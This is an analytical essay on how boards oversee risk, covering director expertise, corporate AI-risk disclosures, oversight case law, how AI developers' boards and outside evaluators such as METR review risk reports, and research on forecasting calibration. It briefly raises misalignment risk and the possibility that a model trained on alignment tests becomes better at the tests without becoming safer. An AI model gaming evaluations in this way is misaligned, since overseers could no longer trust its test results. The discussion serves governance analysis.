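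The study found that directors without expertise often tried hard and meant well, but that their oversight was mostly symbolic, even when they did the same things as expert directors. Suppose two directors each ask whether the company has tested its defences, and the minutes record the same question from both. The security chief says yes, last quarter. The director without expertise accepts this and moves on. The expert asks which systems the testers were allowed to attack, and learns that the payments system was off limits.

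*Inexpert Supervision* also found that directors without expertise did not see their own efforts as inadequate, but their expert colleagues saw the weakness clearly. That looks like overconfidence, although the researchers did not compare anyone's probabilities with outcomes, and expert directors have some reason to think that expertise matters. Interviews can show how people oversee a risk, and these give good grounds for thinking that expertise improves the questions directors ask, but they can't establish whether companies with expert directors suffer fewer breaches.

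AI probably makes the problem worse. A director who ran security ten years ago still knows a lot that is useful, but experience with AI goes out of date much faster. An expert director may also become one more person the rest of the board defers to.

### AI risk in companies that use AI

Outsiders can't read board papers, but they can read what companies disclose publicly. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They looked for statements recognising any of the 24 AI risks that their Delphi panel had rated. A language model did the first sorting, and people checked the classifications.

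Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. For the top 1,000, the estimate was 62%. The risks that companies did mention were mostly familiar ones:

| AI risk | Share of the top 100 that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
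| AI misalignment | 2% |
| Competitive racing | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

The risks that the Delphi experts considered most severe were no more likely to be acknowledged than the others. The correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, but with only 24 risks the margin of error runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a modest link in either direction is possible.

Some of this mismatch is reasonable. The experts rated harm to the world, while a company's annual report mainly covers harm to the company. A mining firm that uses AI to schedule lorries has no obvious duty to tell investors about a worldwide concentration of power. The 6% for overreliance is harder to excuse, because any company using AI can create that risk for itself. In PwC's survey of US directors, 35% named overreliance on AI outputs as a concern. The two samples differ, but the contrast suggests that some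 boards worry about risks their companies don't mention publicly.

A company may manage an AI risk without announcing it, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, so silence doesn't prove ignorance. Companies that do make statements about AI risk may not understand it. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported doing something to reduce AI risk and 68 acknowledged at least one specific risk, but few gave enough detail to show which measure addressed which risk. A board that receives information in that form would learn that the company has safeguards, but not which risks they address. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the results.

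IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. The polling firm Censuswide conducted the survey, and IBM, which sells software for governing AI, paid for it. Eighty per cent of the executives said that an AI incident, such as a data leak or an agent's failure, had reached the board or the top executives in the past year. Of those companies, 40% had changed their AI policy or framework in response.

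The 80% figure counts reports to "the board or the top executives" together, so it would be the same even if every incident had stopped at the chief executive and never reached the board. The 40% is also hard to interpret, because some incidents are too small to justify a new policy, and a company that rewrote its rules after every error would be overreacting.

Nearly all the executives surveyed (98%) said their company had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 37% said it had estimated the financial risk from gaps in its AI governance and had the board review the estimate. When asked who answers for harm done by an AI agent, executives most often chose the chief information or technology officer, but only 17% did so. Companies seem to have found it much easier to assign responsibility for AI risk than to estimate the risk or decide who is accountable for harm.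 The executives were describing their own companies, so the true gap could be wider.

Few of these companies closely check the AI that their suppliers use or sell them. In the same survey, 54% admitted gaps in how they oversee the AI used by vendors and partners, 21% monitored such risks continuously, and 13% required independent assurance or certification.

Directors can sometimes find evidence that neither management nor the seller controls, such as an accident at another company. In McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, a panel discussion, the director Guy Gecht said that after another company's faulty software update caused a worldwide outage in 2024, he asked the two public companies on whose boards he sat how they would avoid the same thing. His question led to a review of their crisis plans. A director can ask this without technical knowledge, and a manager will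 find it harder to play down a real accident than a hypothetical one.

### Do legal duties improve judgment?

Lawyers expect the Caremark duty to extend to AI. Bafus and colleagues think it may do so where AI is critical to a company's business, and point to a 2021 case about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott. The judge wrote that governance "must evolve to address" cyber risks as the law on them develops, though the stockholders lost the case. The duty also has a limit. In *Marchand*, the judges spoke of a company's "central compliance risks", meaning risks tied to laws it must obey. These may well include an AI agent leaking customer data, but might not include a danger that no law yet covers.

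The case for such duties is strongest where directors get no regular reports from managers, as at Blue Bell and at Boeing before the first crash. Requiring disclosure can also change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after they had to report them. But companies can measure their emissions, and anyone can compare the figures from year to year. No company has a comparable measure of AI risk, so a disclosure rule might produce more reporting on AI without improving the underlying risk estimates.

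The cases that stockholders lost support the objection that courts reward a documented process, whatever the directors believe. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, judges dismissed a suit against General Motors' directors, despite customer deaths and injuries, because the company had a system for reporting risk to the board and the stockholders only thought it should have been better. Citigroup's directors won dismissal after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, because nobody disputed that it had procedures for monitoring risk. In another case, directors won even though managers had deliberately hidden the truth from the audit committee.

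Suppose a company's business depends on an AI agent, and the evidence supports a 10% chance that the agent will break the law and cause a serious loss this year. At one such company, the directors get a risk report every quarter, ask a question or two, and believe management's figure of 1%. At another, the directors have never discussed AI at a meeting but happen to think the chance is about 10%. If both companies suffer the loss, the first board has a good defence, but the second may have none, even though its estimate matched the evidence.

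In fairness to the courts, judges who see only cases in which something went wrong would struggle to tell a bad estimate from bad luck. If they punished directors for every disaster that had looked unlikely, boards would have reason to treat every risk as grave. The first board in the example can also improve, because it receives a figure every quarter and could start checking it. The second board was right by accident and has no way to tell when it becomes wrong.

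Following a process isn't enough for a board to oversee risk well. Law firms have drawn practical lessons from the Blue Bell and Boeing cases. Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019), in *The Blue Bell ice cream Listeria outbreak and its fallout*, suggest that any one of several steps might have saved the Blue Bell directors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses that boards should document their oversight in a form they can give to stockholders who demand the records. This is sound advice for avoiding a lawsuit, but *Inexpert Supervision* found that directors can go through the same steps as experts without the substance, and readers of the minutes won't be able to see the difference.

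Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee in 2019, which gave safety reports a permanent route to the directors. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The accident shows that a company can repair the reporting line to its board and still have a serious safety failure on the factory floor. One accident can't show that the directors misjudged the danger, and nobody knows what would have happened without the committee.

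Legal caution may also make the records less useful for judging risk. Bafus and colleagues advise that deciding what to leave out of board minutes is as important as deciding what to include. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit has reason to prefer "the board discussed AI risk" to "the board put the chance of an unauthorised payment by the agent before December at 5%". After a loss, a stockholder could quote the second sentence as proof that the directors knew of the risk.

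The second sentence is still better for a board that wants to learn, because the directors can check it in December. It may also be less dangerous in court than it looks. Judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and on reasonable information. Directors may knowingly accept a 5% risk if the project seems worth it, unless the project itself breaks the law. A dated estimate, recorded with the reasons for accepting the risk, is evidence that the reporting system existed and that someone on the board used it.

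## What the boards of AI developers are told

At a trial in May 2026, two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from outside the company. They also said they had lacked confidence in the information they received. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied any intent to deceive the board.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over whether the company had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had been candid or how well managers had kept the directors informed.

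Both sides may have been telling the truth. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and a chief executive who expects little from a launch has no reason to hide it and little reason to mention it. Directors who rely on managers to tell them about important launches will miss the ones whose importance the managers underestimate. Boeing's directors relied on managers in the same way for news about safety. OpenAI's directors at least had doubts, but directors who doubt a briefing still need another way to check it.

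### Committees and published frameworks

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would receive briefings from company leaders on the safety tests of major models and could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. At Google DeepMind, which is part of a much larger company, the February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework called for plans for handling dangerous capabilities to go to internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. OpenAI's committee has more formal power, but it gets its briefings from the managers whose release it might delay.

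By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed. Robinson's complaint would be a good reason for the committee to ask him, without managers in the room, whether anyone had softened the reports, though it doesn't show that any particular report was wrong.

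Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It includes the score, reasoning and supporting passages for each company on each criterion.

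Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes board oversight and staff who challenge management, was 20%. A company that copied the best governance practices among the twelve would have scored 75%, so most of what the criteria require is already in place at one developer or another. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks did not specify clearly who could veto a decision.

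These scores measure written promises, so a company would get no credit for a forceful safety committee that its framework never mentions. Companies have a legal reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Some of the vagueness may therefore reflect legal caution rather than weak oversight. The benchmark also comes from an earlier paper by one of the study's co-authors, Siméon Campos.

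### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Anthropic has rewritten its framework since that study. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version in early December. It sets out who handles a risk report and in what order:

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Anthropic's own specialists | Assess the risks and write the report |
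| Feedback | Other staff and, usually, trusted outsiders | Look for weak methods and missing evidence |
| Approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead |
| Notification | The same two executives | Send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body of trustees that appoints some of the directors. Normally, the board and the Trust receive the report after the two executives have made their decision. They also receive the staff's criticisms, but the policy doesn't require that they receive criticisms from outsiders.

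Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months covering every publicly available model and any model in internal use that the company thinks poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. For each model, the report gives test results, describes the safeguards and discusses how well they work. It then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also disclose where its safeguards have departed from what the previous report described, which lets directors check earlier assurances against what happened.

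Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment alone, so a part-time director will probably rely on the summary. On about two of those pages, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment. Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the document is about whether Claude can be trusted.

The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves only when "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already create, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Suppose those models create a 4% chance of catastrophe this year, and releasing one more would raise it to 4.1%. Its developer can argue that the increase is small, but if ten developers each release a similar model on that reasoning, the chance reaches 5%. It makes sense to require more signatures for an argument that any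 competitor could also use. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role", and the executives who want to go ahead are the most likely to make that call.

Directors also have some sources of information besides the two executives. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report, so many people could challenge it if it were misleading.

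In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe an easily overlooked benefit of Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its implied promise to pause. Under earlier versions of the policy, concluding that a model had reached a higher danger level could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to reach that conclusion. Its specialists can now tell the board that a risk is high without automatically halting the company's work, but the company can also call a risk high and carry on. Williams and Freund accept that trade-off on balance, but they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest requiring board approval before the company deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

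### Who can call in an outsider

Anthropic must commission a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions go that far. The company itself decides whether a model is highly capable.

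A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible reason. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If training normally became nine times more effective each year (three times the computing power and three times the efficiency), at the doubled rate it would become 81 times (9 × 9) more effective each year. In July, Anthropic clarified that overall progress has to speed up, so it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it by as much.

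Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review of any report. According to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. A reviewer can't have a financial interest in the company, and nobody working on the review can be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic.

The timing of a mandatory outside review limits its usefulness to the board. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt. A director who reads the report promptly will form a view before the reviewers comment, and in most cases the executives will already have acted. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review first.

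In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the standard for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thinks the company has already met it. She works at the evaluator METR, but she was giving her own opinion and had not seen the confidential evidence.

### The survey of sixteen employees

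METR's review of the February 2026 report found the case for a "very low" rating inadequate, and it shows in detail what an outsider can catch. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The model had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomy that they were no longer very informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

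The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people could all choose it whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%, so it can't support a rating of "very low". The wording also leaned towards reassurance. One heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, and the company told employees in an opening line that it would use their answers to rule a higher danger level in or out.

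Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also thought that contacting only the people with worrying answers could push them towards milder ones. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

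METR recommended asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and letting respondents answer with any percentage. It expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

Yet METR agreed with the "very low" rating, based on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Some of the best evidence for the rating therefore emerged only after Anthropic had published it. The executives turned out to be right, but a director who read the February report could reasonably have had much less confidence in the rating than the report expressed. If the next model had been able to automate research, the same survey might have missed it.

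### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report raised the question of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company told the public with what it wrote in the private version that METR read. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

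Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". Both are accurate, but a reader of the public version could easily imagine 1.3. The threshold is defined as a doubling in the pace of progress, so the public wording hid how close the company might be to it.

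Anthropic's directors should have received the private version, since the policy requires the executives to share the underlying report with them. Directors of a company that buys from Anthropic would have seen only the public version, which included the reassuring part of the finding but omitted the doubt.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A board that asked only whether METR agreed with the rating would miss this second finding, which is more useful because an early warning is meant to make people prepare while the risk is still low.

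### What the evaluator can see and what it can publish

METR has worked under different terms each time, and they affect how much its agreement is worth:

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report, further confidential documents and answers to questions | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
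| Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive confidential data | Could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that it had |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the second of these as relatively lightweight. They made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. A reviewer who has only the company's report can test whether the conclusion follows from its evidence but can't tell whether the company left out a bad test result.

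METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went deeper than its earlier reviews, but more was kept from readers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers therefore have to accept METR's interpretation without seeing the alternatives. This is close to deference, although they can examine METR's public record.

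Anthropic's own directors don't have this problem if they read the unredacted evidence and METR's full findings. Outside review could help them more than it helps anyone else, provided the reviewer briefs them directly and before the executives decide.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says that, except where noted, none of the companies withheld anything important to the report's conclusions.

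SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator is not a meaningful check, for three reasons. METR has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it, and its staff are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's rules for formal reviewers exclude relatives, partners and housemates, but not old friends.

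The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can take back any power it gives METR by announcement. The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, which a reviewer that lacked independence would be unlikely to do, but it accepted the company's overall rating in both of its reviews of automated research. The ratings may have been right, or friendly reviewers may have been willing to criticise the arguments but not the conclusion, and an outsider can't yet tell which. The Trust could reduce the doubt by commissioning a second reviewer with no connection to METR and comparing the two reviews.

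Even a fully independent evaluator would lack a settled method. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. For example, a company might report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or only better at the tests. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that everybody knows, whereas an AI evaluator often has to decide what a claim means before checking it, so two competent evaluators could disagree without either making a mistake.

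Companies can't report failures they haven't noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models, according to The Next Web's account of the August risk report. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem.

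Anthropic disclosed the failure itself, as its policy requires. It used one of its models to search the contractors' messages and found 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, which left 62 others. This result is fairly reassuring, but its reliability depends on how well the model searched.

The February risk report had come out nine months into the gap. Reading it more carefully would not have revealed the failure, since the people who wrote it presumably didn't know about it. An evaluator with access to the company's systems might have found the failure by comparing the total number of exchanges with the number the filters had checked.

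## How leaders revise their beliefs, and what training changes

When an evaluator such as METR reports a finding, the directors who read it already have some idea of how dangerous the company's models are, and they have to decide how much the finding should change that idea. Statisticians have an exact rule for this. Researchers have tested how closely officials follow this rule, and whether training improves people's sense of how sure to be.

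### How far a belief should move

Bayesian updating, named after the clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines a prior belief with new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. If both follow a bell curve, the rule is:

new belief = prior belief + k × (evidence − prior belief)

k = prior variance / (prior variance + evidence variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and k is the fraction of the gap between belief and evidence that the person should close by revising the belief.

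Suppose a director expects 4 AI incidents a year, with a standard deviation of 2, and so is about 95% sure the number is between 0 and 8. An audit then estimates 8. How far the director should revise that expectation depends on the audit's standard error, which measures how far off its estimate is likely to be by chance.

| Audit's standard error | k | Belief after the audit | Standard deviation after the audit |
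|---|---|---|---|
| 1 incident | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 incidents | 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

A director who ignores precision might split the difference and estimate 6 incidents both times. The director would then still underestimate the problem after the precise audit and be too alarmed after the rough one, having raised the estimate by 2 incidents when the evidence supported an increase of 0.8.

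A director can also follow the rule correctly and still go wrong by starting out too sure. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2, even the precise audit should move the belief only to 4.8. The director's mistake was ruling out 8 incidents without good reason before seeing the audit, though colleagues might call the small revision stubbornness. Asking directors for a range before they see the audit would reveal this overconfidence.

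The rule works only if each piece of evidence is new. If a director reads about the rough audit in four board papers and counts it as four audits, the belief rises to 6 instead of 4.8. President Bush could easily have made the same mistake with his morning articles on Iraq, which often repeated a single source. The standard error also covers only chance. It doesn't account for incidents that nobody logged or for a vendor that chose easy tests, so most audits are less precise than they look.

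### How officials respond to new evidence

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured k in 400 people, recruited mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level staff in government agencies, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Senior politicians often rely on briefings from people like these, so the sample resembles the managers who write board papers more than the directors who read them.

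Each person imagined a programme, such as free school meals, in a place where 90% of children were enrolled in school. They used on-screen sliders to spread their probability over the possible effects on enrolment. They then saw the results of two imaginary studies, which Vivalt and Coville had randomly set above or below that person's prediction. Some people saw narrow confidence intervals around the results, some saw wide ones and some saw none. Finally, everyone set the sliders again.

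People moved further on good news, meaning results above their prediction, than on bad news. Their k was about 0.17 higher for good news. When Vivalt and Coville kept only answers with a k between 0 and 1, the gap shrank to 0.08, which could be chance. Only 55% of answers fell in that range. The rest moved away from the evidence or overshot it, so the sliders were a noisy measure of what people believed.

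People also paid too little attention to the confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville simulated someone with the typical biases reading six studies, a usual number for a topic in development economics. That person would think the programme about 9% more effective than a Bayesian would. Their 95% credible interval (the range they are 95% sure contains the true effect) would be 2.2 percentage points wide, when the evidence justified 3.2. However, in direct comparisons of people who saw wide and narrow intervals, the neglect was often not statistically significant.

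People did give some weight to precision. When they advised on how to divide a small amount of real money, those who saw wide intervals recommended 8.4 percentage points less for the programme and 5.7 points more for further research.

Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, despite knowing less about the programmes. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how they revised their beliefs. If the same holds for AI, an expert's advantage over a director is existing knowledge, and the expert may misread a new test result much as a director would.

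Presenting precision as a sample size helped, though Vivalt and Coville tested this on 877 online workers and not on policymakers. The workers bid tokens for the results of studies that would help them win a prize:

| | Bid for the most precise study | Bid for the least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| What a Bayesian would have paid | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| Workers who saw a 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
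| Workers who saw the equivalent sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

The workers were better at distinguishing good studies from poor ones when they saw sample sizes, but still much worse than they should have been. They also paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that conveyed the same information, which suggests that many did not understand what a confidence interval is. A board would probably learn more from "15 of 500 tests" than from "3%, plus or minus 1.5 points".

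The finding on good news is hard to apply to AI risk because these experiments tested beliefs about development programmes, where good news was always a higher number. For a director reading about AI incidents, good news is a lower number. We can't tell from the experiments whether people favoured welcome news or high numbers. If people favour welcome news, directors will react too strongly to a clean audit and be falsely reassured, but if people are drawn to high numbers, directors will react too strongly to a bad audit.

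The bias toward good news may not be universal either. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira et al., 2021) reports a similar test on 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. These officials make decisions themselves, so they are closer to directors. They gave more weight to larger studies of early-childhood programmes, though less than a Bayesian would, and showed no clear preference for good news. About a quarter did not change their estimate at all.

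Evidence also changed what mayors did. In a separate experiment with 1,818 mayors, Hjort and colleagues invited some at random to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Attending the talk raised a municipality's chance of using such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. But the letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and the talk may have worked partly by reminding mayors that the option existed. It would be much harder to persuade leaders to cancel a profitable AI project.

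### Officials who were too sure

Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* uses the largest public collection of probability judgments by national security officials. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officers and civilians from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgments while attending courses at four military colleges. Each read 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and gave the chance that each was true. This is how their numerical answers turned out:

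| Chance the officials gave | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

The officials knew something, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But they were so overconfident that their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and 68% of them did worse than that. About 96% would have improved by making every answer less extreme. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

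They were also too ready to believe whatever statement they read. For 280 questions, Friedman gave some officials one version and others its opposite. For example, some estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to no more than 100%, but they added up to 110% on average and exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false. A board that asks how likely the filter is to catch forged invoices may therefore hear a more hopeful answer than one that asks how likely it is to miss some. Friedman suggests spreading the probability over several possibilities instead of judging a single claim.

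A short warning reduced the overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading a notice that earlier groups had been overconfident and that nearly everyone would have scored better with less certainty. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not see it. Their answers averaged 23 points from 50%, compared with 28 for the other group, and this extra caution accounts for 91% of the improvement. The notice made officials less certain overall but did not help them much to tell true statements from false ones, and they still scored worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50% to every question.

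Friedman stresses that these were quick survey answers from a single sitting. The study therefore gives no evidence that the warning had a lasting effect, and it may only have made the officials more cautious temporarily. The officials also answered alone, whereas boards decide as a group, which can correct individual errors or make them worse.

### Analysts who were not sure enough

Friedman advises officials to give a likely event a probability closer to 60% than 90%, and to adjust other people's advice in the same way. Readers of one Canadian intelligence unit's reports would have been wrong to do this.

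*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) evaluates 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' unit put scores out of ten beside its verbal probabilities. The analysts were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts, and their Brier score was 0.074. When their confidence was off, it was usually too low.

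Mandel and Barnes looked for the best correction, using this formula:

corrected forecast = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original forecast. If a is above 1, the formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, and if a is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%. The best value for the Canadian analysts was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92%. Using that value cut the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. For the officials in Friedman's survey, whose 90% judgments proved true 57% of the time, a would have to be about 0.13. Applying that value to the Canadian forecasts would have cut a forecast of 90% to 57%, when the best value would have raised it to 99%.

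The two Brier scores can't be compared fairly because they come from different sets of questions, as the mathematician MacKay explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025). The Canadian analysts made forecasts in their own specialty, and some may have been easy, such as that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. But easy questions don't seem to explain the analysts' underconfidence, because it was greater on the harder forecasts. It was also greater on forecasts that mattered more to policymakers.

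Mandel and Barnes think accountability made the analysts cautious. A manager reviewed each forecast, colleagues commented on many, and the analysts had to defend their work to sceptical readers. The officials in Friedman's survey had no one to answer to. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by varying the amount of accountability.

The study has some weaknesses. Barnes had promoted the scoring system, although experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to judge. Counting them as partly right or unknown raises the Brier score to 0.090, which is still very good. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which could be coded, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

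A director who answers off the top of their head in a meeting is much like the officials in the survey. A risk officer whose figures have gone through several reviewers is closer to the Canadian analysts, but a manager who reviews those figures may want the project approved, whereas the analysts' managers had no policy to promote. A board therefore can't assume that its advisers are overconfident or underconfident, and has to check their record to find out.

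### What longer training adds

The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, tested whether training has lasting effects. In each of four yearly tournaments, it randomly assigned volunteers to less than an hour of training or none, and they then forecast world events for about nine months. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better. They were ahead at the beginning and end of each tournament, so brief training can still help months later. Taking part in an earlier tournament made no significant difference by itself.

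The training covered how to average several estimates, how to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, and which biases to expect. It also taught people to begin with a comparison class, meaning a group of similar past cases. A board considering a payments agent might look at every company known to have used one for a year, and take as its starting estimate the share that had an unauthorised payment. In the final tournament, trained forecasters noted which principles they had used, and those who cited comparison classes tended to be the most accurate. However, the forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and may have used them on easier questions.

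According to Chang and colleagues, earlier analyses found that the training improved discrimination as well as calibration, so it did more than make people generally cautious. But the participants were keen volunteers who chose their own questions, and the results cover only those who answered more than 30 questions a year, which is more practice than most directors would do.

Longer training doesn't guarantee a better result. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The analysts gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population, and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger.

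The analysts' ranges were much too narrow before the course and much better after it. They were already underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered people's confidence without making them better at judging when they were likely to be right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone would not obviously lower confidence on both tasks.

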